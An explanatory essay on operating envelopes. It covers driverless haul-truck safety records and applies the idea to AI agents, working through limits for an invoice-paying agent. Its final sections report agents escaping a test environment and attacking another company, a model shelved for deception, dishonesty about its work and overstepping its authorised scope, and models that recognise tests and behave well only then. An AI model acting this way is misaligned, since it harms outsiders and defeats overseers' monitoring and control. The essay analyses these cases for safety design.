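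Delays in approving changes can reduce safety as well as production. A software fix for a detection fault doesn't help until someone approves it. If approving a map change takes two days and the pit changes every day, the map will always be wrong. Crews will then find ways around the procedure, and the mine will have the same kind of mismatch that put the water cart in the truck's path.

Slow approval could keep drivers in dangerous jobs. According to NIOSH, powered haulage consistently accounts for the greatest number of fatal accidents in mining. If driverless trucks prevent some of those deaths, every unnecessary month of delay matters. How many they prevent is uncertain, since automation also creates new hazards for the people who remain. There also seems to be no published estimate of how many deaths result from slow approval. The possible harm from delay is a good reason to employ more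 people to assess changes, but not to skip the assessment.

Treating every change alike makes approval slow. A mine could prepare a checklist for routine road moves, so that a surveyor and a controller can complete one within the shift. New tasks and higher limits would still need the full process. Anyone in the control room could lower a speed limit or close a road at once and justify it later, as someone needed to do when the rain reached Jimblebar. But tighter limits can also cause trouble. Closing one of two haul roads sends all the traffic down the other, so the controller still has to warn the drivers there.

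## What the incident record shows

The case against slow approval depends on driverless trucks being safer than the trucks they replace. They very likely hurt fewer people, but the most detailed public figures come from a single mine, and most of the improvement there came from taking the driver out of the cab. It's much less clear that the trucks went wrong less often.

### A count from one mine

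Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of people who worked around the trucks. Pascoe describes it as the first study of its kind. He and his supervisors, Shirley McGough and Janis Jansz, later published the incident counts in a peer-reviewed World Safety Journal paper, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022). The paper doesn't name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick's *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023) identifies it as BHP's Jimblebar.

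The mine switched from manual to driverless trucks between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. Pascoe read 1,223 incident reports from its database and found 998 that involved a haul truck. He classified each by who or what was driving, what happened and which hazard caused it, then divided the counts by hours driven. The hours and the "all other incidents" row below are calculated from his figures.

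| | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Hours driven | about 585,000 | about 499,000 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Incidents classed as injuries | 136 | 3 |
| All other incidents per million hours | 735 | 860 |
| Most common incident | Driver injury (24%) | Truck leaves its lane (44%) |
| Most common hazard | Driver unaware of the situation (25%) | Wet or slippery road (27%) |

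The driverless fleet's incident rate is 11% lower overall. If the two fleets had the same underlying rate and incidents were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 8% of the time. But incidents aren't independent, because one storm can make several trucks slide, so chance would produce such a gap more often than that, and the gap is weaker evidence of a real difference.

Injuries fell from 233 per million hours to 6. Many of the drivers had hurt their backs, shoulders or necks, and Pascoe and his colleagues point to heavy loading, long periods of sitting and rough roads. Excluding injuries, the driverless trucks had 17% more incidents per hour than the manual ones.

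Even the count of three driverless injuries may be too low. One person hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was hurt when a truck's retarder engaged during a test, and a third put a hand into a spinning laser scanner. Haight and Burgess-Limerick date the water-cart collision at Jimblebar to August 2014, within the study period. The water cart's driver had minor injuries but does not seem to be among the three, probably because Pascoe coded collisions separately. The manual count could be missing injuries for the same reason.

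Some kinds of incident did disappear. Manual trucks failed to give way to each other 74 times, a failure that the reservation system eliminated among driverless trucks. But driverless trucks left their lanes 190 times. They also braked abruptly when the network dropped or when they detected an object, and they couldn't tell a tumbleweed from a road divider. In the early stages, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone would brake at once from 60 km/h.

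The two fleets probably didn't record the same things, so those 190 lane departures may not be comparable with the manual trucks' 20 slides. A driverless truck has an assigned lane in its software, so the system can register every departure. A driver who drifts a metre wide and corrects it has little reason to file a report. Another 135 driverless incidents are "proximity detections", in which the system identified a possible collision. In some of those, the safety function was presumably working as intended.

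Staff also filed incidents inconsistently. When Pascoe searched the database for health and safety events, he couldn't find some truck incidents he knew about. They appeared once he added events with a "financial" impact, which is how staff had classified a significant portion of the driverless incidents. A search for safety events alone would have made the driverless trucks' safety record look much better.

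### The 91% fall

Other publications tend to repeat a different result from the same paper. Its yearly chart, which combines manual and driverless trucks, shows the site's rate at 589 incidents per million hours in 2014, 858 in 2015, 724 in 2016, 540 in 2017 and 51 in 2018, an overall fall of 91%. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* calls the collision risk of driverless trucks "markedly lower" and uses the Jimblebar analysis as its example.

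The World Safety Journal paper also gives the site's average over the whole period as 921 incidents per million hours. That is higher than every yearly figure in the chart, which is impossible for an average of those figures. The 921 agrees with the separate manual and driverless rates, so the inconsistency is in the chart, perhaps because it uses different hours. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

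Most of the fall also happened in one year, when the rate dropped by a factor of ten. Automation could have caused that drop, or the mine could have changed what it recorded. Either way, the chart counts sore backs and dented trays along with collisions, so it doesn't measure collision risk. The 91% figure isn't safe to quote until someone reconciles it with the rest of the paper.

### What the companies claim

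BHP claimed in 2022 that driverless trucks had led to 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its non-automated mines. The statement, as Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote it, gives neither the number of collisions nor the hours driven. BHP also reported that events that could have killed someone fell by 65% across its Western Australian iron ore business between 2018 and 2022. It credited automation with part of this fall, but it was also running an anti-collision programme for other vehicles.

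Rio Tinto's claim compares rates, about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its automated sites and 2.76 at its manual sites. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain a tenfold difference based on many events, but this one may be based on few. At 0.27 per million hours, a fleet of 100 trucks working 20 hours a day would have about one near miss every five years. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also point out that most of Rio Tinto's automated sites are in Australia, so the comparison is partly between countries.

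Jimblebar's 135 proximity detections work out to 271 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's figure, so the two companies can't mean the same thing by "near miss".

Fortescue's chief executive said in the statement about the Christmas Creek collision that the company's driverless trucks had "safely travelled" 24.7 million kilometres since 2012, according to *Not so autonomous*. At about the same time, E&MJ, a mining magazine, reported that the fleet had hauled more than a billion tonnes. Neither figure is an incident rate, because neither comes with a count of incidents.

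The choice of denominator affects a mine's collision rate. Suppose all of a mine's collisions happen at intersections and excavators. If its haul road doubles in length, its collisions per kilometre halve, although each trip is as dangerous as before. If it buys trucks that carry twice as much, its collisions per tonne halve.

### Why a fair comparison is hard

A mine that automates its trucks changes much more than the driver. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list well-designed and well-maintained roads as a key safety requirement for driverless trucks, but better roads would have helped manual trucks too. The trucks may also be newer, and the traffic rules and software change. For instance, driverless systems in Western Australian mines could not predict where a manned vehicle was heading until after the water-cart collision, so the driverless trucks in the later years Pascoe covers were not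 the same system as in the earlier ones.

Official injury rates don't show whether automated mines are safer than manned ones. WorkSafe WA (2026) puts the injury rate in Western Australia's mines at 5.8 per million hours worked in January to March 2025, down from 6.7 in the previous quarter. It reports surface and underground mines separately, but doesn't distinguish automated sites from manned ones.

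Automation can raise an injury rate while reducing the number of injuries, because the rate is calculated per hour worked by people. Suppose a mine has 20 injuries in 4 million hours, or 5 per million. Its truck drivers account for 1 million of those hours and two of the injuries. If automated trucks replace all the drivers and nothing else changes, 18 injuries remain in 3 million hours, or 6 per million.

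A better study would follow several mines that automate at different dates and compare each with mines that have not yet automated. The manual trucks would carry the same position recorders as the automated ones, so that lane departures were counted the same way in both fleets. The study would also record how many hours people spent near moving trucks. Mining companies could do most of this with equipment they already own, but none seems to have published such a study.

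### Which failures get reported

Regulators could pool data from many mines, but only for events that mines have to report. The Department of Mines and Petroleum suggested how to treat failures specific to automated machines:

| Event | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| Machine leaves its designated area because of a malfunction | Yes |
| Machine starts without an "all clear" | Yes |
| Machine doesn't stop when commanded | Yes |
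| Machine doesn't change speed or direction when commanded | Yes |
| Near miss with an oncoming vehicle | Potentially |
| Machine doesn't start when commanded | No |

Leaving out failed starts makes sense for a regulator, since a truck that won't start endangers nobody. But the reports can't be used to measure how reliable a system is, because a truck could ignore half its start commands without appearing in them. Unnecessary stops have no row of their own either, so one may go unreported unless the truck then slides out of its area or hits something.

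Few incidents at automated mines are made public. In the regulator's published summaries for January 2010 to May 2021, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents involving automated machines, 53 of them involving haul trucks. The Jimblebar mine's own database had 432 driverless truck incidents in less than half that time. In 18 of the published cases, a manned vehicle entered a stretch of road that the system had reserved for a truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. Another ten published cases involved lost traction.

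The two researchers could get detailed incident descriptions only from Australia. They also searched 91,957 US incidents from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment, probably because few such machines worked there, and perhaps because of how people wrote the reports.

Newer publications have the same limitation. *Traffic management and vehicle interaction*, a special feature that came with WorkSafe WA's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025), describes collisions and rollovers but doesn't count automated machines separately.

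### What a record without deaths proves

Neither Pascoe's tables nor the Western Australian incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe include a death caused by a machine in autonomous mode. Both cover only Western Australia, and neither goes beyond 2021, so they can't show that this has never happened.

Recent deaths need checking before anyone adds them to the count. On 24 July 2026, a passenger in a light vehicle died in a collision with a haul truck at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. The truck had a driver, who was uninjured, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026). The death could easily be misattributed to a driverless truck because such trucks work at Goonyella, also in Queensland.

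On 6 July, a miner in the United States died when the haul truck he was operating collided with another. MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026) counts this as the country's 16th mining death of the year and the fourth in powered haulage. It doesn't state whether the other truck had a driver, so it is not yet clear whether the collision involved an automated truck.

Suppose a fleet has had no deaths. If deaths occur at random at an average rate λ per hour, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). This falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. So after *T* hours without a death, the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

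Jimblebar's driverless trucks worked about 499,000 hours in Pascoe's study, and his tables record no deaths. The rule of three puts the upper limit on their death rate at one every 166,000 hours. A fleet of 50 trucks working 20 hours a day covers 365,000 hours a year, so the record is compatible with about two deaths a year. The manual trucks also had no recorded deaths, in slightly more hours.

Showing that driverless trucks kill fewer people than manual ones would take much longer. Western Australia had five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012, according to official figures that Pascoe and colleagues cite. If we assume, purely for illustration, that 500 manual trucks worked 20 hours a day throughout that period, there was one fatal incident every 9.5 million operating hours. A driverless fleet would need to run for about 28 million hours without a fatal incident before we could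 be confident that its rate was lower.

That would take 78 years with 50 trucks, or five and a half years with the 706 driverless trucks that Haight and Burgess-Limerick report in Australia in 2022. So the industry as a whole may already have enough hours to settle the question, or will soon. But there is no published total of those hours together with a complete list of deaths.

### An empty cab or a working limit

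Even convincing evidence that fewer people had died would not show why. The expected harm from a truck is roughly how often it goes out of control, times the chance that someone is in the way, times the chance that they are hurt. An empty cab reduces the chance that someone is in the way, and the operating envelope is supposed to make the truck go out of control less often as well.

*Significant Incident Report No. 277* (Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, 2019) describes a death in June 2019, when a 110-tonne haul truck rode over a windrow and fell down a pit wall. A driverless truck that did the same with nobody below would hurt no one, but its operating limits would have failed just as badly.

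Something close to that happened in May 2018, when a driverless truck slid down a wet ramp, rotated about 90 degrees and rolled onto the side with the cab, according to one of the summaries that Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce. In another summary, lightning struck a driverless truck and one of its tyres exploded, damaging the cab. Both would count as successes for automation in a tally of injuries, and in one sense they were, because a driver in the cab might have died. But they are not evidence that the trucks' limits worked.

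The people who remain also prevent some of the harm. At Jimblebar, staff learned to set speed zones in wet weather and to clear trucks past obstacles that the software couldn't identify. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), based on interviews with 25 employees at a Western Australian mine, examines the tasks left to people and how they adapted to them. If a fleet has a good record because its controllers keep catching problems, that record could worsen when they leave.

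The clearest evidence that a limit works comes from cases where someone was in the way. In January 2018, a driverless truck was turning at an intersection when a light vehicle drove towards it without giving way. The truck detected the vehicle and stopped, and the vehicle passed less than 10 m in front of it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. They warn that such trust could plausibly get someone killed on a road as slippery as the one in May.

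## Writing an operating envelope for an AI system

The truck in that near miss stopped in time because its stopping distance was shorter than the road available. An AI agent that pays bills similarly keeps acting between the moment something goes wrong and the moment someone halts it. Its developers can write an operating envelope for it much as a mine does for a truck. Several groups have proposed ways to do this, and most start from the operational design domain (ODD).

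### Proposals so far

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the ODD from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks without stating what it is for. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, never a "generic" vehicle. Her ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the route to harm (such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these and rate each hazard for severity and frequency. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because it was trained on unrepresentative images. She rates this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency.

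Khlaaf gave examples but ran no trial, and left estimating likelihood to later work. Her categories help an assessor look for hazards, but they don't supply limits that software could check while a system runs. The paper dates from March 2023, before AI agents were in wide use, and has no category for the actions a system may take.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency defines the ODD broadly enough to cover any AI-based system and each machine-learning component in it. Its guidance so far deals with Level 1 and Level 2 applications, which assist a person or work alongside one. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, divides that guidance into trustworthiness analysis, assurance, human factors and risk mitigation. Christensen and colleagues' collision-avoidance test shows that researchers can try the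 idea in aviation, where conditions such as altitude are numbers. An invoice's amount and due date are also numbers, but no instrument measures whether the invoice is genuine.

More recent work includes permission in the operating envelope, alongside physical conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, describes a robot that can get through a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it at certain hours by hospital policy. During those hours, the corridor is outside the robot's ODD. Under the paper's proposal, assessors can certify physical conditions, sensors, context, authorisation and social norms separately, although the paper acknowledges that these may interact. Separate certification therefore has the same weakness as separate limits on grade, load and speed.

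The most detailed proposal for agents comes from finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines an "operating boundary" with four parts: how autonomously the agent works, its ODD, the classes of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. Each part implies a test that the agent can fail. For example, a bank may claim that a person reviews every material action. If the logs show that the person approves everything without really looking, the bank has to classify the agent as more autonomous than it claimed. The paper is a working draft and proposes trials on real deployments as the next step.

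A framework from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of companies is closer to use. Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, published in July 2026, puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). The framework is not regulatory guidance. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* (2026) reports that companies have applied it to routine payments within set mandates. Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026) reports that MAS has released an open-source version for experiments. None of these sources gives an error rate or a count of blocked payments, so it's hard to tell how well the checkpoint works.

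### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. About 400 invoices arrive each working day, averaging $600 each. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order and sends a payment instruction to the bank. The table gives a first draft of the agent's envelope, with invented figures and the same columns as the haul truck's. An asterisk marks the rows that depend at least partly on the model's own judgement.

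| Variable | Limit | How it is monitored | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | On the approved list, with bank details unchanged for 10 days | Payment software compares the account number with the list | Reject the payment; a person phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Amount | $5,000 per payment; $10,000 per supplier in any 7 days | Payment software keeps running totals | Hold the payment for a person |
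| Rate | 20 payments a minute | Counter in the payment software | Refuse further payments and alert the person on duty |
| Data sources | The invoice and the company's own order and delivery records | The agent has credentials for nothing else | Log the attempt and hold the task |
| Hours | 9 am to 5 pm on working days, with a named person on duty | Clock and duty roster | Queue invoices until the next working morning |
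| Match with the order* | Same goods and quantity, price within 2% | Software compares the numbers; the model matches the descriptions | Hold the invoice for a person |
| Genuineness* | No sign of forgery, and no text that tries to instruct the agent | The model reads the invoice | Stop work on it and show a person the original |

Software outside the model can enforce the first five rows. If the cap is $5,000, the payment software blocks a $6,000 payment regardless of what the model has concluded or what instructions someone has hidden in the invoice. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) proposes guardrails of this kind for agents with one narrow job, such as an airline's support agent that can use only reservation tools. A general-purpose agent is harder to restrict because nobody can list everything it might need to do.

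The weekly limit per supplier is there because the agent could otherwise split a $20,000 invoice into four payments of $5,000, each within the cap on a single payment. Under the weekly limit, the software holds the third payment.

These limits cap the loss, but they don't ensure that payments are correct. An agent could meet all five and still pay approved suppliers for goods that never arrived. Only the last two rows address that problem, and they are the least dependable. Hsu and colleagues list a check by a second model as a control, but if one model misses a forgery, the other may well miss it too.

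The agent also needs its own bank credential. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers in November 2026 not to give agents their account logins, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. The advice applies to companies too, because an agent using the finance manager's login has the finance manager's limits, and the bank can't tell which of them is paying. MAS plans a protocol that would let a bank check an agent's identity and mandate. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* describes a planned trial in which the company sets the mandate and the bank sets the controls. If both enforce the $5,000 cap, a mistake in the company's settings won't remove it.

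### Exposure before a halt

For the invoice agent, the equivalent of stopping distance is the money that can leave before someone stops it. If the agent makes *r* payments a minute of up to *c* dollars each, and detecting the fault and stopping the agent takes *t* minutes, the exposure is

*E* = *r* × *c* × *t*

At 20 payments a minute, each capped at $5,000, a fault that takes 3 minutes to detect and stop could produce 60 payments totaling up to $300,000. Reaching that total would require payments to at least 30 suppliers, because each can receive at most $10,000 a week. If the agent were paying ordinary invoices twice, 60 duplicate payments would total about $36,000.

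Exposure, unlike braking distance, is proportional to each of its three quantities, so halving any one of them halves exposure. The company should therefore start with whichever is easiest to reduce.

| Change | Exposure | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | – |
| Detect and stop within 1 minute | $100,000 | Faster monitoring, and probably more false alarms |
| Lower the cap to $1,000 | $60,000 | People handle every larger invoice; 60 a day at 3 minutes each is 3 hours' work |
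| Lower the rate to 2 a minute | $30,000 | The day's invoices take 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 20 minutes |

Lowering the rate limit sacrifices the least by a wide margin. Suppliers usually allow weeks for payment, so it hardly matters whether the last payment goes out at 9.20 am or 12.20 pm. The first draft allowed 20 payments a minute only because the software could handle that many. A system that approves card purchases in milliseconds couldn't accept the same delay.

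The counter has to cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies limited to 2 a minute each can still send 20 a minute.

The 3 minutes is the least certain figure. If the alarm doesn't sound and the fault runs for an hour, even the slower agent can send 120 payments worth $600,000. A cap on the total, say $60,000 in any hour, holds however long detection takes, and a normal day's $240,000 could still go out within four hours. The hour has to be a rolling one, because if the count reset on the hour, the agent could send $60,000 just before 10 o'clock and another $60,000 just after.

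Some errors take far longer to notice. If a criminal persuades staff to change a supplier's bank details, the company may find out only when the real supplier asks for its money a month later. The hourly cap doesn't stop these payments, because each one looks normal. The limit of $10,000 a week per supplier still applies, but the company could lose $40,000 in four weeks.

### Half-finished payments

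Stopping the agent doesn't by itself put the accounts in a safe state. If the agent is stopped after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after a restart.

In a safe state, the ledger marks every invoice as paid, unpaid or uncertain, and nothing can pay an uncertain one. To reach this state, the software can write a unique reference to the ledger before it sends each payment instruction. The bank refuses a second instruction with the same reference, and after a halt the software checks each open reference against the bank's records. The company should test this by halting the agent at every step and counting the duplicate payments. Hsu and colleagues expect the most autonomous agents to have a tested safe state, with evidence that they can preserve data and reverse changes as well as halt.

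A paused agent is also different from a secured one, because a new invoice or a scheduled job may restart it. To secure it, someone must suspend its bank credential, freeze its queue, and stop its scheduled jobs and any other agents it has started. Staff should do this before they correct the ledger or edit the supplier list. Otherwise they are in the same position as the two operators who walked up to waiting trucks. Sending the model a message to stop isn't enough, because that works only if the model reads the message and follows it.

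Anyone in the finance team should be able to stop the agent. The person on duty should decide when to restart it, after finding the cause and resolving every uncertain invoice. If the fault involved bank details, a second person should also have to agree. The agent should not be able to restart itself. After a restart, it should discard its earlier plan and work from the current ledger, since someone may have paid a few of the planned invoices by hand. The company needs a way to pay by hand in any case, because urgent bills will otherwise create pressure to restart too soon.

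### Widening the limits after a good record

After a month in which the agent makes about 8,000 payments without a known error, the company may want to raise the cap to $10,000. By the rule of three, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, or three wrong payments a month. All of the month's payments were also for $5,000 or less, so they provide no evidence about larger invoices, which may have more complicated terms and attract more fraud.

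A better test is to have the agent prepare the larger payments for a month while people approve them, and to count how often the reviewers correct one. The count is useful only if the reviewers actually check. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting harmless but wrong proposals among the real ones, blocking them before they take effect, and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 9 out of 50, a month without corrections is weak evidence that the agent made no mistakes. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established what catch rate is good enough, and that staff need protection from employers who would use the results to punish them.

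If the test goes well, the company raises the cap and leaves the other limits unchanged. At 2 payments a minute, exposure over 3 minutes doubles to $60,000, and the hourly total keeps it from going higher. A wrong payment should automatically restore the old cap until someone finds the cause.

The record also applies to only one version of the agent. In the worked examples from Hsu and colleagues, a claim of reliability lasts a month, or until a material change to the model, its tools or its controls, whichever comes first. A company whose supplier replaces the model every few months will have to repeat the trial each time, or keep the old version running while it tests the new one. A company that finds this too burdensome should keep the narrower limits.

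### Actions that nobody can undo

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading data is at one end, and changing permissions and creating other agents are near the other. Moving funds is irreversible. Based on the action alone, they consider a fully autonomous agent that only reads data less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The bank in their payments example doesn't let its agent move money, but the invoice agent does move money, so its payments need more protection than the general limits provide.

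**Delay.** The payment software can hold each instruction for *w* minutes before sending it to the bank. Exposure then becomes *r* × *c* × (*t* − *w*), or zero if *w* is longer than *t*. If the hold is 10 minutes and it takes 3 minutes to detect an error and halt the system, no money leaves, provided the halt also cancels the held payments. This reduces exposure more than any change in the exposure table. Payments on invoices that aren't due for weeks could be held for a full day, which would also give a person time to review the queue. But a delay can't stop a wrong payment if nobody notices the error until the hold is over.

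**Second approval.** The payment software can hold a payment until a second person approves it with their own credential. Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes a Singapore government framework that calls for such checkpoints at significant steps. Reviewing all 400 payments at 2 minutes each would take over 13 hours a day, and reviewers would soon approve them without reading. Reviewing only the 20 large or unusual ones would take 40 minutes. Reviewers need to see the original invoice and the account number, because an agent that has misread an invoice will also summarise it wrongly.

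*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procurement agent that writes to official records at every step while a person monitors it and may intervene, but doesn't approve individual actions. Monitoring can shorten the time to detect a fault, but some payments will already have gone out by then because no one had to approve them first.

**Staging.** The agent can send $50 to a new account and the rest after the supplier confirms receipt. A criminal would also confirm receipt, so the company has to call a number it had before the new account details arrived. For a large batch, the software might release ten payments, wait for someone to check them and then send the others.

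**No permission.** The invoice agent should have no tool for adding suppliers, changing bank details, altering its own limits or creating other agents. This is the strongest protection because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement or a reviewer's attention, and it causes little inconvenience because staff seldom need to do these things. But a second agent can undermine it. If one agent can edit supplier records and another can pay suppliers, together they can send money to an account that no person has approved. Hsu and colleagues therefore call for testing the whole system as well as each agent.

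The same options apply to agents that don't handle money. A recycle bin turns deleting a file into a delayed action. Emails containing confidential data are harder to handle, because nobody can recall them once the hold ends, and software can't reliably tell which text is confidential. An agent that reads such data probably shouldn't be able to email outside addresses at all.

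## Does industrial practice carry over to AI systems?

The invoice agent is an easy case because it has one job and most of its limits are numbers. Other agents write code, search the web and work for days on whatever someone asks of them. The argument for giving them operating envelopes too has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Operating envelopes reduce severe harm in industry.
2. They do so through general features: written limits, monitoring that is independent of the machine's main software, a defined stop and controlled change.
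3. AI systems can have counterparts of those features.
4. So the companies that build and use AI systems should adopt them.

All three premises are open to doubt, and events in 2026 weakened the third. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, left the company this autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should adopt safety methods from other industries. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his demand that they run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Someone will eventually make a mistake, he argues, so a company has to arrange its work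 so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. He also thinks a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

Others want to import the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why each system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins and colleagues write from safety assurance, the field where safety cases originated, and see limits in the versions that AI developers have borrowed.

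The best counterargument is that nobody can do enough of this work in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model that staff used internally for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It took this as support for iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in steps and fixing problems as they appear. If OpenAI is right, engineers who write an envelope beforehand will miss some of the most important hazards.

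Robinson thinks iterative deployment is no longer enough. But mines also introduce machines in stages, so the disagreement is about how much damage a company may risk at each stage to learn something, and whether outsiders bear any of it. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises a different doubt in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He worries about "the enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's safety guidelines, by which he seems to mean listing known problems and dealing with each in turn. He wants OpenAI to complete the whole list, but he doesn't think that would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

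### Isolation and the empty cab

Most of the fall in injuries at the best-documented driverless mine came from taking drivers out of the trucks. There is much less evidence that the operating limits prevent accidents, so an AI developer who copies those limits may be copying the part of mine automation that did the least to reduce injuries.

The best reply is that AI developers have an equivalent of the empty cab, because they can run an agent where it can't damage anything valuable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access. The company runs them in restricted environments called sandboxes, puts those inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. This is close to elimination in a mine's hierarchy of control.

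A truck can haul ore without a driver in the cab, but an agent that can't reach anything outside its sandbox can't pay a supplier or book a flight. Much of an agent's value comes from its access to outside systems. The mining evidence therefore supports isolating agents during training and testing, but it is weaker support for limits on deployed agents. Those limits need separate evidence, such as records of harmful actions they blocked, comparable to the case of the driverless truck that stopped less than 10 m from a light vehicle.

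### Authority over the site

A mine operator controls its site. It can fence the ground, lock the gate and train everyone who enters, and the law holds it responsible for what happens inside. An agent with internet access, however, acts on computers that belong to other people. Hugging Face, for example, was not a party to OpenAI's evaluation and had no stop button for OpenAI's agents.

Inside a developer's own data centres, the comparison holds much better. The developer decides which machines a model runs on, which credentials it has and which network connections exist. That control weakens as the model moves beyond the data centre, at about the point where it could harm more outsiders. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during research. As access widens, it relies increasingly on system-level controls and on alignment, meaning the model's own tendency to act as its developers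 intend. Once a model is in internal use, employees can let it reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

AI developers also answer to weaker outside authority than mines do. A mine inspector can order work to stop, whereas AI companies have largely set their own conditions for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that call for halting development if safeguards are insufficient, and that the companies may revise as they learn more. Laws have started to supplement these policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practices relate to California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. Its risk process applies to models OpenAI has released, but to models used internally only in some cases,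 for risks that arise from circumventing oversight.

In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". Courts haven't tested that claim. The lawsuit also concerns incidents that have already happened, whereas an inspector can close a ramp before anything slides down it.

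The comparison can still be useful, because mining didn't begin with settled authority either. Driverless trucks had been in commercial use for seven years when Western Australia published its code. But an AI developer can copy a mine's internal rules today without anyone outside the company being able to enforce them.

### What nobody can measure or list

A surveyor can measure a 10% grade before any truck reaches it, but nobody has an instrument that shows whether a model is being honest or has recognised that it is being tested. Without one, nobody could measure whether a model was staying within a written limit on honesty. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, titled one section of an essay on the rise of machine intelligence "Intellect we don't fully understand".

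Developers can build much of an AI system's operating envelope by setting limits on things that software outside the model can measure, such as network destinations, credentials and spending. They have only partial measurements of other properties, such as honesty. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within what the user has allowed. It would go ahead without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

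The tests were therefore good enough to rank two versions of a model and to stop the worse one, which makes them a counterpart to commissioning tests at a mine. The result also shows that a newer version can be worse at keeping to its limits, so a good record with the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

Showing that a model is safe enough is harder than showing that it is worse than the last one. A haul truck's brakes work the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but Robinson warns that a model may recognise a test of its alignment, behave well, and act differently in real use. Suppose a model oversteps its scope in 1 out of 100 real tasks, but recognises 9 out of 10 tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see about 1 failure in 1,000 tests, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong number.

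The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set levels at which this blocks further progress. Monitoring is a further check that continues after the tests end. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that OpenAI's system examines a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors.

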